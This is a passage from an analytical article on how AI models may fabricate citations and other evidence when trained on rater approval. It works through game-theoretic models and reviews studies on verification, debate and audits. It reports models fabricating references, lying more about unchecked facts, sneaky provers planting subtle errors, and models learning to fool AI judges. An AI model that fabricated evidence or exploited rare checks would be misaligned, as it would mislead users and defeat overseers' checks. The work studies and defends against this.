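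Experts seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions. The researchers clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim, and they were less drawn to long answers and long lists of citations than Search Arena users were.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes and separated the effect of the number of citations from that of the variety of sources. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if it led by one standard deviation in variety, but 3.5 points less likely to win if it led by one standard deviation in number of citations. With variety held constant, extra citations mostly repeat the same sources, and the researchers who voted may have disliked that repetition. In a second, much smaller set of judgements, experts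 also marked down answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list.

Raters can see that kind of mismatch, and how varied the citations are, without opening a source. Experts can also often tell from a familiar title whether a source is relevant. Their better judgement therefore doesn't prove that they checked more, and a model trained on their votes could still learn to attach relevant, varied citations to claims that the sources don't support.

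### The raters who matter most

AI companies pay people to rate answers for training, but nobody appears to have published how often these raters check claims. The closest data come from the paid participants in the experiments, but the experimenters wanted to observe them and did not need their verdicts. Professional raters may check more often if they are instructed to verify claims and supervisors audit their work. But they may also be short of time, like the rater of Google's answers, who had 15 minutes for a 500-word answer. No public evidence shows which influence is stronger.

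Raters who can open sources don't necessarily do so. The annotators in both collections that Hou and colleagues analysed could open the cited works, but so could the 189 people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues who never did. Developers may well have records of whether raters open sources, since the software that shows answers to raters could log every click, as the experimenters' software did.

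A language model that rates answers from their text alone cannot check the sources, so its check rate is zero. Hou and colleagues had four models judge the same pairs of answers as the human experts, without giving them the sources. A one-standard-deviation lead in variety of citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, about three to four times the effect on the human experts. The effect of the number of citations varied by model. For Skywork, the only one of the four trained specifically as a reward model, a lead in number lowered the chance of winning by 12.8 points, while two of the others showed no significant preference.

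## How fabrication turns evidence back into cheap talk

Suppose again that each of the 100 correct answers in the running example has a genuine reference as proof and that the 200 wrong answers have none. If the model attaches a forged reference to every wrong answer and nobody checks the references, all 300 answers look alike, so p stays at one third and the rater rejects everything. A reference then gives the rater no more information than the statement "I checked this carefully".

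Checking some of the references makes the others more credible only if it changes what the model does. Suppose the rater checks half of them at random and rejects every answer whose reference proves false. The rater would have rejected a wrong answer without a reference anyway, so the model loses nothing by continuing to attach references to all the wrong answers. The rater now knows the truth about 150 answers, but p is still one third for the other 150.

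### The price of getting caught

Let an approval be worth 1 to the model, and let a caught fabrication cost it L. With L = 4, one caught fabrication cancels out four approvals. If the rater checks a share q of the references and approves the answers whose references they leave unchecked, a fabricated reference earns the model on average

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q(1 + L).

Fabrication therefore raises the expected reward while the check rate is below 1/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for L = 1, 20% for L = 4 and 10% for L = 9. It is 100% for L = 0, when raters reject a fabrication without penalizing it further. A training scheme that gives a wrong answer the same zero reward with or without a false reference has L = 0, however carefully its raters check.

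In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people looked at the address of a citation for about 10% of the answers that had one. Raters who checked that rarely could deter fabrication only if L were at least 9 and their checks were reliable. If a check exposes only half of fabrications, the rater has to check twice as often, which is 40% of the time for L = 4.

### How often the rater will check

The rater also loses something by checking. Let c now be the loss from one check and w the loss from a wrong decision. If a share f of the references are false, and f is at most one half, a rater who approves without checking loses fw on average, while one who checks loses c. So checking is worthwhile only if f exceeds c/w.

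Neither side can settle on a fixed habit. If the model never fabricates, the rater has no reason to check. If the rater never checks, the model gains by fabricating. If the model fabricates everywhere and checks are cheap, the rater checks everything, and then fabrication stops paying. Economists call this an inspection game. In its equilibrium each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from a change:

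- the rater checks a share 1/(1 + L) of the references;
- a share c/w of the references are false.

With L = 4 and c/w = 0.1, the rater checks 20% of the references, and 10% of all references are false. There are about 11 false references and 100 genuine ones, so the model fabricates a reference for roughly one in 18 wrong answers. The rater checks about 22 references, finds two false ones and approves about nine wrong answers, so 291 of the 300 decisions are right.

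| L | c/w | Check rate | False share of references | Wrong answers approved | Rater's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 20% | 10% | 8.9 | 11.1w |
| 9 | 0.10 | 10% | 10% | 10.0 | 11.1w |
| 4 | 0.05 | 20% | 5% | 4.2 | 5.3w |
| 4 | 0.30 | 20% | 30% | 34.3 | 42.9w |

The total loss includes both mistakes and time spent checking, compared with a loss of 100w for a rater who rejects everything. Raising the penalty L from 4 to 9 does not change the false share. The rater checks half as often, so slightly more wrong answers get through, and the time saved exactly offsets the extra mistakes. Faster checks, however, do reduce fabrication.

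The rater would do far better with a binding promise to check just over 20% of references. The model would then stop fabricating, and the rater would lose only 2w by making about 20 checks per 100 genuine references. But those checks would never find a fabricated reference, so a rater who is free to stop checking will be tempted to do so.

A check saves the rater at most w/2, because even at p = 1/2, where the rater is most uncertain, a guess is right half the time. If c exceeds w/2, nobody checks, the model can attach a reference to every answer, and the reference is cheap talk. For c between w/3 and w/2, the outcome depends on expectations. The equilibrium with random checks still exists, but so does one in which the model fabricates references for all 200 wrong answers and the rater rejects everything without checking. Only one reference in three is genuine in that case, so a check would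 save the rater w/3, which is less than c.

If checking a claim costs $7.50, as Niwa and colleagues estimate, a check is worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs the rater more than $15, and the false share falls to 10% only if a wrong decision costs $75. For a paid rater whose mistakes nobody discovers, w may be close to zero, even if the mistakes are expensive for the company or its users.

### The game with language models

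Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse nearly the same game between an AI model that solves problems and another that audits the solutions. In their equilibrium, too, the solver's rewards determine how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver misbehaves. To reduce misbehaviour, a developer would therefore have to increase the auditor's reward for catching it.

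They also point out that learning models generally won't settle at this equilibrium. When fabrication is rare, auditors learn to check less, which makes fabrication profitable again, and the cycle repeats. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) also finds no fixed pattern when a buyer can cheaply test a model that a seller may have misdescribed.

Agarwal and colleagues try to fix this by repeatedly changing the rewards. They trained a small solver that could write a program or abstain, and an auditor that could write one test to expose a bug. A control program switched between eight reward schemes according to the results. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%, but stayed at about 60% under two fixed schemes and when the solver trained alone. On a separate set of 400 problems, 57% of responses were wrong programs, compared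 with 84% under one of the fixed schemes, but the solver abstained so often that it also solved fewer problems. They trained each method only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, tested whether penalties deter a model that only reads about them. One GPT-4.1 agent played a trader who proposed deals and made claims about their risk. Another played a risk manager who audited 30% of the proposals. If V is the trader's gain from getting a bad deal approved, misreporting stops paying once the probability of detection reaches V/(V + L), leaving aside the cost of writing the claims:

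| V | L | Detection needed | Audit failure rate | Approved deals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

In theory, misreporting raises an agent's expected payoff in the first two cases but not in the third, provided that audits always expose it. In practice, the agents behaved almost the same in all three. Bańka and Chudziak interpret the low rate of bad approvals as successful deterrence, but with V = 1 and L = 2 the rate was below 1% even without audits, so there were few bad approvals to deter. The agents also read the payoffs in a prompt and were not trained on them. A model rewarded thousands of times for undetected fabrications could behave quite differently.

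### A sender that fixes its rule in advance

In the inspection game, the model decides whether to fabricate after it knows whether its answer is right. Bayesian persuasion, a theory the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, instead assumes that the sender commits to its rule beforehand.

Suppose the model commits to marking all 100 correct answers "verified", along with 100 of the wrong ones chosen at random. A marked answer is correct with probability one half, so the rater approves it. The model gets 200 approvals, compared with none under cheap talk and 100 under complete honesty. The rater correctly approves 100 answers and correctly rejects 100, but also approves 100 wrong ones. Rejecting everything would produce the same 200 right decisions, so only the model benefits.

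This works only because the model is committed to its marking rule. Otherwise, it would gain by marking each of the 100 remaining wrong answers too. It would then mark all 300 answers, and p would fall back to one third.

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, add a detector that flags each false statement with a known probability d and never flags a true one. The rater sees the flags but doesn't know which unflagged statements are false. Getting caught carries no penalty beyond the effect on the rater's belief. Their graphs use a prior of one third and a threshold of one half, as in the running example.

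The sender can let through 100 unflagged lies before p drops below one half. If it lies about a share s of the 200 wrong answers, 200s(1 − d) of these lies escape, so the best choice is s = 1/(2(1 − d)), as long as this is at most 1. Better detection therefore leads to more lying:

| Detection rate | Lies about wrong answers, committed sender | Approvals | Rater right | Approvals, uncommitted sender | Rater right |
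|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 25% | 67% | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 50% | 100% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 75% | 93% | 160 | 240 | 150 | 250 |

Up to a detection rate of 50%, the rater gains nothing, because the extra lies exactly cancel the extra information. In the inspection game with L = 4, by contrast, a check rate of 25% would have ended fabrication altogether because of the penalty.

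Above 50%, the committed sender has no more wrong answers to lie about and starts lying about correct ones. At 75%, it calls 53% of its correct answers wrong. The detector flags most of these statements, which proves that the answers are correct. This gains the sender ten more approvals than calling every answer correct, but an AI model seems unlikely to do the same.

The last two columns show a sender without commitment that calls every answer correct. At a detection rate of 25%, an unflagged answer is correct with probability 0.4, so the rater rejects it. At 50%, this probability reaches one half, and the sender wins 200 approvals. A better detector can therefore help the sender whose lies it detects. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) reports numerical results in which this can also happen in a related model.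 That model reduces to cheap talk if the detector gives alarms at random and to verifiable disclosure if the detector is perfect.

Min and Ederer's extensions are even less encouraging for the rater. If a committed sender can also make a vague statement that is true in every case, it can avoid detection completely, and the detector is worthless at any strength. An AI model can make many statements like this, such as "researchers have studied this question in detail". Detection is also worthless if answers come in three or more grades of quality and the rater still only approves or rejects, because a flag shows that the stated grade is false but not which grade is true. Rare false alarms make a committed sender lose some approvals without helping the rater. With d below 50% and false alarms on 1% of true statements, the sender would get 198 approvals and the rater would still be right 200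 times.

Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, report that a committed sender facing a large audience sends less informative messages when checking becomes easier. They explain that bold claims invite scrutiny. This result deserves less weight than Min and Ederer's, because in Lukyanov and Safaryan's model people gain most from checking when they are least certain, not when a claim is bold.

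### Detection without commitment

Detection helps more when the sender can't commit and quality comes in degrees. Suppose answers are equally likely to be bad, middling or good, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The rater marks each answer at the quality they expect, and a detector flags 25% of false claims. In one equilibrium, the model describes good and middling answers truthfully but claims that bad ones are good. The unflagged claims of "good" then include all the good answers and three quarters of the bad ones, so each gets a mark of 1/1.75, or 0.57, while flagged claims get 0.

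When its answer is middling, the model gets 0.5 for saying so. If it claimed the answer was "good", it would get 0.57 three times in four. The rest of the time, the rater would catch the exaggeration, take the answer for a bad one and give it 0. The average would be 0.43, so the model does better by telling the truth. With cheap talk alone, every answer would get 0.5 and the rater would learn nothing.

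Dziuda and Salas (2018) described this pattern for a sender that always wants a higher mark. The worst senders imitate the best, while those in the middle tell the truth. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, shows that if the two sides' interests partly coincide, complete honesty is possible even when the receiver detects fewer than half of all lies.

These detectors examine every claim at no cost to the receiver. In *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, Shaver (2025) instead lets the receiver decide whether to pay for a check, at a cost the sender doesn't know. The equilibrium with three grades then no longer holds, because only honest senders claim "middling". The receiver would have no reason to pay to check that claim, so a model with a bad answer could make it without being caught. Shaver finds that, apart from one borderline case, liars in equilibrium must use every claim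 that honest senders use, for the same reason.

As checking becomes nearly effortless in Shaver's model, receivers check almost everything, but the worst senders still lie because a bad answer gets the lowest mark whether they admit to it or get caught. In the inspection game, by contrast, nearly effortless checking reduces fabrication almost to zero because L makes getting caught worse than being honest. If checking takes a great deal of effort, Shaver's model approaches ordinary cheap talk.

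Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, assume that both sides know the cost of a check. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, the best senders make precise, true claims, the worst imitate them, and the receiver checks these claims at random. Senders in the middle make a vague but true claim that the receiver doesn't check. The information from checks is worth exactly as much as the checks cost, so the receiver benefits only because checking deters some lies. Likewise, the rater in the inspection game gains only from the 189 wrong answers that arrive without a false reference.

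Sadakane and Tam also find that the receiver can do better by learning only that a claim is false than by learning the truth. Suppose a rater finds a false reference, then works out how good the answer is and marks it on its merits. A model with a middling answer then loses nothing by exaggerating, since it gets 0.5 if the rater checks and possibly more if not. Marking the answer down for the false reference preserves the deterrent but treats some decent answers harshly.

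Lying may also make a sender worse off even if nobody catches it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) assumes that this loss grows with the size of the lie. Almost every sender then exaggerates, and the receiver discounts the claims. Exaggeration hurts senders and misleads nobody on average, but it persists because the receiver would discount an honest claim too. Low-quality senders still reveal their quality through their inflated claims, while those near the top all make the same highest claims, so the receiver can't tell them apart. The more a given lie hurts the sender, the closer claims get to the truth.

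Kartik names random audits with penalties as one source of such costs. Another is the effort of falsifying something. A language model may need little effort to fabricate a reference, but more to fabricate a set of test logs that have to agree with one another. In *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, Barton (2022) finds that a small cost of lying, in the form of a slight aversion to it, can stabilise communication when only two states are possible, but doesn't always do so when there are more.

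### Whether a trained model is a committed sender

Researchers disagree about which of these theories fits a language model. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their tests because a model usually writes after seeing the relevant input and can't commit to a rule that outsiders could verify. Shin prefers Bayesian persuasion because training on human preferences shapes a whole policy for producing text and favours the policy that raters reward most.

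Training produces a policy, but it doesn't give the language model a committed sender's reason to limit its lies. A committed sender fabricates references for only 100 of the 200 wrong answers because it expects that more lies would make the rater reject everything. In a typical round of training, the reward model stays fixed while the language model adapts to it. A false reference that wins approval raises the reward, and the reward doesn't account for the damage to the credibility of other references. If the reward model approves every answer with a reference, training pushes the language model towards fabricating references for all 200 wrong answers.

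During such a round, only the rater's side has committed to a rule. If the reward model receives only the text, that rule is never to check. Developers could instead fix a check rate above 1/(1 + L) and keep to it even when the checks find little. An individual rater in the inspection game has no reason to do this.

A language model's rule for answering stays fixed between releases, as a committed sender's would, but few users know how often its references are wrong. The developer may fit the theory better than the model does, because a company that expects customers to discover its error rate has a reason to limit fabrication across all answers.

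Min and Ederer's results suggest that partial commitment can be enough. In the running example, the sender can still win its 200 approvals if its rule binds at least half the time, or at least one third of the time when the detection rate is 25%. Better detection can hurt the rater here, because a sender whose rule binds one third of the time can persuade only once detection reaches 25%. The rater then loses what the weaker detector had revealed.

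Experiments don't settle whether training would teach a sender to limit its lying. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made small models more persuasive, including towards models they had not trained against. They learned to give more information and make better-calibrated claims, as Bayesian persuasion predicts. However, they trained against a fixed language model, which could not learn to discount claims from a sender that lied too often, so the experiment can't answer the question.

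*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to do without prior commitment by having the persuader explain its rule during the conversation. An AI model could write, "I mark an answer as verified only when I have run the tests." If a rater can't see whether the model follows this rule, the statement is itself cheap talk.

### The same models under three sets of rules

Mahmud and colleagues observed how language models behave as the opportunity to check claims changes. In their game, MixTalk, the sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and the receiver has to estimate all of them. The receiver can check half of the facts, but has only two to eight checks. Each check reduces the receiver's payoff, and making a claim slightly reduces the sender's. If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion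 in that round, including what its true claims would have earned.

When an answer is rejected for containing a false reference, rejection alone penalizes the model only if the answer would otherwise have been approved. A model with a mostly good answer therefore risks losing approval by adding one invented citation.

Mahmud and colleagues ran a tournament of the game MixTalk between five models, then repeated the game for one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, under two other sets of rules. Under cheap talk, where claims were free and unchecked, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more than in MixTalk. Under full disclosure, where the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact the sender chose to disclose, the sender largely stopped fabricating but left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under full disclosure,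 less accurate in MixTalk and least accurate under cheap talk, where it also disbelieved more true claims.

These shifts match the theories of cheap talk and disclosure, but they come from a single pair of models that newer ones have replaced. The cheap-talk version also removed both the checks and the cost of making claims, so the missing checks may not explain the whole increase in fabrication.

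In the main tournament, too, senders lied more about facts that the receiver could not check. On a scale that weights each fact by its importance, Grok's misstatements in the larger game averaged 0.09 for facts that the receiver could check and 0.41 for facts that it could not. GPT-4.1 mini misstated nothing in either category and had the lowest overall rating as a sender. Kimi K2 Thinking fabricated heavily and was the best sender in the smaller game. Grok overtook it in the larger game, where receivers had more checks and caught Kimi more often.

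Too much checking also lowered payoffs. As a receiver in the smaller game, GPT-4.1 mini estimated the facts about as accurately as most of the other receivers, but spent at least twice as much on checks. Its average payoff was −0.20, while the others earned between 0.36 and 0.56. When Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok, as receiver, advice based on the most successful receivers' habits, including a limit on checks, its payoff in the larger game rose by 6.5%, mainly because it spent less on checking.

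### Which model applies

An answer can fall under several of these models. For example, a rater might rerun the code and spot-check a few references but have no way to test the claim that the work was done carefully. The last column gives figures for the running example.

| Condition | Model that applies | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check the claim, or a check costs more than half as much as a wrong decision | Cheap talk | The model can attach the claim to any answer; the rater rejects all 300 and is right 200 times |
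| The model can withhold evidence but not forge it, and the rater knows what evidence should exist | Disclosure | Silence counts as bad news; the rater is right 300 times |
| The model can forge evidence, checks are cheap enough, and getting caught carries a penalty | Inspection game | The rater checks 1/(1 + L) of the items and c/w of them are false; with L = 4 and c/w = 0.1, the rater is right 291 times |
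| The model's rule is fixed and known, and nobody can check | Bayesian persuasion | 200 approvals, half of them for wrong answers; the rater is right 200 times |
| The same, but a detector flags some lies and getting caught carries no penalty | Min and Ederer's model | More lying as detection improves; no gain for the rater until it exceeds 50% |
| Quality comes in degrees, the model can't commit, and somebody may detect a lie | Cheap talk with detection or costly verification | Exaggeration for the worst answers, more honesty about middling ones |
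| Lying is costly in itself, and more so for bigger lies | Kartik's model | Inflated claims that the rater discounts, closer to the truth as the cost rises |
| The reward rule is fixed, approves any answer with evidence and never checks it | None of these; the model adapts to a rater who doesn't learn | Fabrication for every wrong answer; 300 approvals, of which 100 are right |

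## Ways to keep evidence checkable

Developers and raters can partly choose which of these conditions hold. They can build systems that cannot forge certain kinds of evidence, have something other than the model run the check, make checking easier, or change how fabrication is rewarded. Each remedy covers only some claims, and training on approval pushes a model towards the claims that no check covers.

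### Quotations that the model cannot invent

Software can restrict which words a language model may choose next. GopherCite, a question-answering system, used this to guarantee that its quotations matched the source word for word. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The system sent the question to Google Search and showed the model text from the resulting pages. The model wrote its answer, the title of a page and a symbol that opened a quotation. The software then allowed only words that continued an exact passage from that page. Without this restriction, the trained model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time.

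Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of requests for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its answers scored worst, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%. One drawback was computing time, since the system wrote up to 64 answers to each question and showed only the best.

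The restriction guarantees that the quoted words come from the page, but not that they are relevant. When Menick and colleagues imposed it on a model without the special training, only 21% of its explanations were plausible and supported. The share rose to 42% when they let the model answer freely and had a program pick the sentences on the page most similar to its answer.

Support doesn't guarantee truth either. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. This means at most 37% of the supported answers were truthful and informative, so the rater in the running example would reject every supported answer, even though the quotations are genuine. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. A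 correct answer would have been harder to support, because few pages state that the drink doesn't make people grow wings.

The reward model that scored the answers during training received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so it could not penalise a quotation whose meaning the next sentence reversed.

Some AI services use pointers instead. The model gives a position in a document the user supplied, such as sentences 14 and 15 of document 2, and software copies the text from there. A pointer to a passage that doesn't exist fails automatically, and a reader can jump to the surrounding text. But the model still chooses the passage, and it can write sentences that have no pointer. In the survey example, it could give a valid pointer for the advice to use one half, then add without a pointer that the company needs 1,068 replies.

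### Checks that run outside the model

A rater who runs the tests must make sure the model can't change them or the recorded result. The rater's system should also isolate the program so that it can't damage other files. If the model has never seen the tests, it can't fit its code to them.

Hidden tests lose much of their value if the model can keep replacing programs that fail. Suppose the tests catch 80% of the 200 wrong programs in the running example, and every replacement is also wrong and has its own 20% chance of passing. Then 40 wrong programs pass with one attempt, 98 with up to three and 118 with up to four. The probability that a passing program is correct falls from 0.71 to 0.51 and then to 0.46, so allowing a fourth attempt makes a pass worthless to the rater. The rater's system should therefore limit the attempts or at least count them.

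When an event can't be repeated, such as a search the agent made last week, the rater needs a record that the model could not have written. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the model can only request an action. The surrounding software performs it and creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and short codes computed from the input and the output, which change if anyone alters either. The software then signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't produce a valid receipt itself, though it can still mention one that doesn't exist.

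Checking this kind of signature requires the same secret key that created it, so an outside rater has to trust whoever holds the key, often the company that runs the agent. Receipts can also contain private material, so *Actions with Receipts* (2026) recommends limiting who can access them and how long they are kept. It also reports separately whether the records are intact and whether they support the agent's claims, because a record can be intact even if the test it describes was useless.

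Receipts don't prevent selective disclosure. A model that ran ten tests could show only the genuine receipts for the three that passed. The receipts in this system have no consecutive numbers, so the rater can't tell from those three that seven are missing. The rater needs the complete log or at least a trustworthy count of the runs.

Even a complete log can mislead a rater who checks only whether a value appears in it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four AI judges on values that an agent had passed to its tools. For 59 wrong values, the judges received excerpts from the agent's history in which the value appeared. The excerpts raised the average score each judge gave by 14 to 39 points. Three judges then accepted 28 to 49 of the wrong values, and the fourth accepted two. The excerpts showed only that the number had occurred somewhere, just as a search of the survey program's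 log would find 1,068.

Hardware can provide a record too. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer, and its hardware can issue an attestation, a certificate of which program is running inside. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested what language models make of such a certificate. Each of ten models played an agent selling an invention. In a secure environment, software would delete the conversation if there was no deal, so the seller would have no reason to hold back. Another model scored how much the seller disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything):

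| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the environment is not secure | 0.303 |
| A statement that it is secure | 0.445 |
| The same statement and a passing attestation | 0.468 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.091 |

The bare statement raised average disclosure six times as much as adding a passing attestation did. The effect of the passing attestation varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. Seven models disclosed more when the attestation passed, and three disclosed less. All ten disclosed less when it failed.

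The attestation was simulated, and the models saw only a tool's reply that it had passed or failed. A cautious model could reasonably treat that reply as another unverified statement. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of trust. Still, the results are a reason to have an ordinary program verify an attestation and act on the result, rather than let a language model decide how much weight to give the attestation.

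### Answers trained to be easy to check

When the evidence is an argument, training can make it easier or harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to get school mathematics problems right, with no reward for clarity. Its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

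Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then plays one of two roles. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats.

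Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover had trained only against a small model. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct far more often, but still less often than those of a model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the rates as about 60% for the helpful solutions and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

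The method needs problems with known answers, and it also trains a model to deceive. Its deceptive solutions came to contain subtler errors, and people caught fewer of them, though this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to judge, and when it was very small, training became unstable.

Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work. One model learns to solve problems, and a second, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping its answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. That version may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing, which is meant to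 keep mistakes visible. Nobody has tested the method on people, and the models were small and old.

Making an argument clearer also helps a rater judge only what the argument contains. The survey calculation omits the size of the company, and a clearer version would still omit it.

### Verified quotations in a debate

If a model quotes selectively, an opponent with a reason to quote what it left out could counter this. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. Each question had two possible answers, and two AI debaters with the full story each argued for one. A program compared their quotations with the text and marked each as verified or unverified. The study compared this with a single AI adviser, which had the same quotation tool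 and argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

| What the judge had | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

In experiments by Khan and colleagues, verified quotations from a single adviser helped AI judges very little. Selecting the adviser's most persuasive arguments made the judges less accurate, but the same kind of selection made them more accurate when there were two debaters. This difference matters for training on approval, which also selects for persuasion.

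AI judges did best when they saw only quotations and worst when they saw only arguments, so the prose around the quotations mostly helped the wrong side. The judges also sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to, so deleting such quotations may be safer than labelling them. When human judges of a debate were wrong, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations.

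Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, measured how far genuine evidence can mislead a judge that also has the source. AI judges decided whether videos promoted scams, with still images, the title, the description and a transcript in front of them. They then read an argument for the wrong verdict, built from genuine quotations and images. The table shows how often this turned a correct verdict into a wrong one:

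| Judge | Misleading argument alone | Arguments from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V (9B) | 57.6% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Hearing both sides greatly helped the weakest judge, but the best ones were already hard to mislead and gained nothing. A judge can also become more accurate yet easier to mislead. When Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen judge on correct verdicts, its accuracy rose from 82.3% to 92.7%, but the share of its correct verdicts that changed after a misleading argument heard alone also rose, from 8.5% to 12.9%. Training on debates reduced this share to 2.2%. For images, their software confirmed only that a cited image existed, so a debater could still misdescribe it.

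In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged controversial claims about COVID-19 with the help of AI systems that cited sources. They were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after hearing one adviser. Among people who started with the right answer and heard an adviser argue against it, only 49.3% kept it. A session took about 11 minutes, while the rater of Google's answers had 15 minutes for a whole task.

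Debate may help people more than it helps AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about little-known technologies. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after they heard a single adviser. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but most AI judges showed no comparable gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests one reason. For two pairs of models working on programming problems, the judge took shortcuts in 92% to 100% of its wrong approvals, most often by repeating a debater's claim as if that verified it.

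### Rewards that depend on checks

Random audits deter fabrication if the penalty is large enough for the check rate, but real checks also condemn genuine evidence. Suppose a check exposes a share d of fabricated references and wrongly flags a share e of genuine ones. With an approval worth 1 and a penalty of L, fabrication stops paying when the audit rate q reaches 1/(d(1 + L)). At that rate, a genuine reference earns on average

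1 − qe(1 + L) = 1 − e/d.

With d = 0.8 and e = 0.1, a genuine reference loses an eighth of its value. If the check wrongly flags 40% of obscure works, a genuine reference to one of them loses half. Increasing the penalty L doesn't help, because the result doesn't depend on it. Audits with an inaccurate check would therefore push a model towards citing famous sources or citing nothing.

Automatic checks of references can be very inaccurate. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic verification agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. It could not distinguish an invented work from one missing from its databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim it was cited for. The study therefore had an AI judge with web search review the 31,980 references that the first check had not confirmed. The study accepted the confirmed references without review,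 which had worked on earlier data but failed on this set.

Rewarding a model for passing an AI checker also rewards it for fooling the checker. Zhang and colleagues would let a model act as the checker in their protocol only if there is a known limit on its chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model being checked writes. No such limit is known for ordinary AI judges.

A developer can also give credit only for items that pass a check. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system with a similar rule. A program accepts the verdict "supported" only if the AI judge names a passage that supports the claim, with a confidence of at least 0.6, and reports that the evidence covers the whole claim. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This stops the judge from giving a "supported" verdict without a source. But the judge itself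 supplies the confidence score and decides whether the evidence covers the claim, so a confident misreading still passes.

Another possibility is to let a critic influence the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from known answers. The critic helped more later in training, when accuracy held steady with it but fell without it because the model learned to fool the judge.

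The critic could fool the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain a real error.

Rewarding a model for claims that pass a check encourages it to pad its answers. If three of an answer's four claims pass, adding six trivial true ones raises the share that pass from 75% to 90%. A rater could weight each claim by how much the answer depends on it, although that takes judgement and time. A model can also keep a doubtful claim but stop presenting it as something to check. In the link-checking experiment, a model could have passed by removing a dead link and keeping the sentence.

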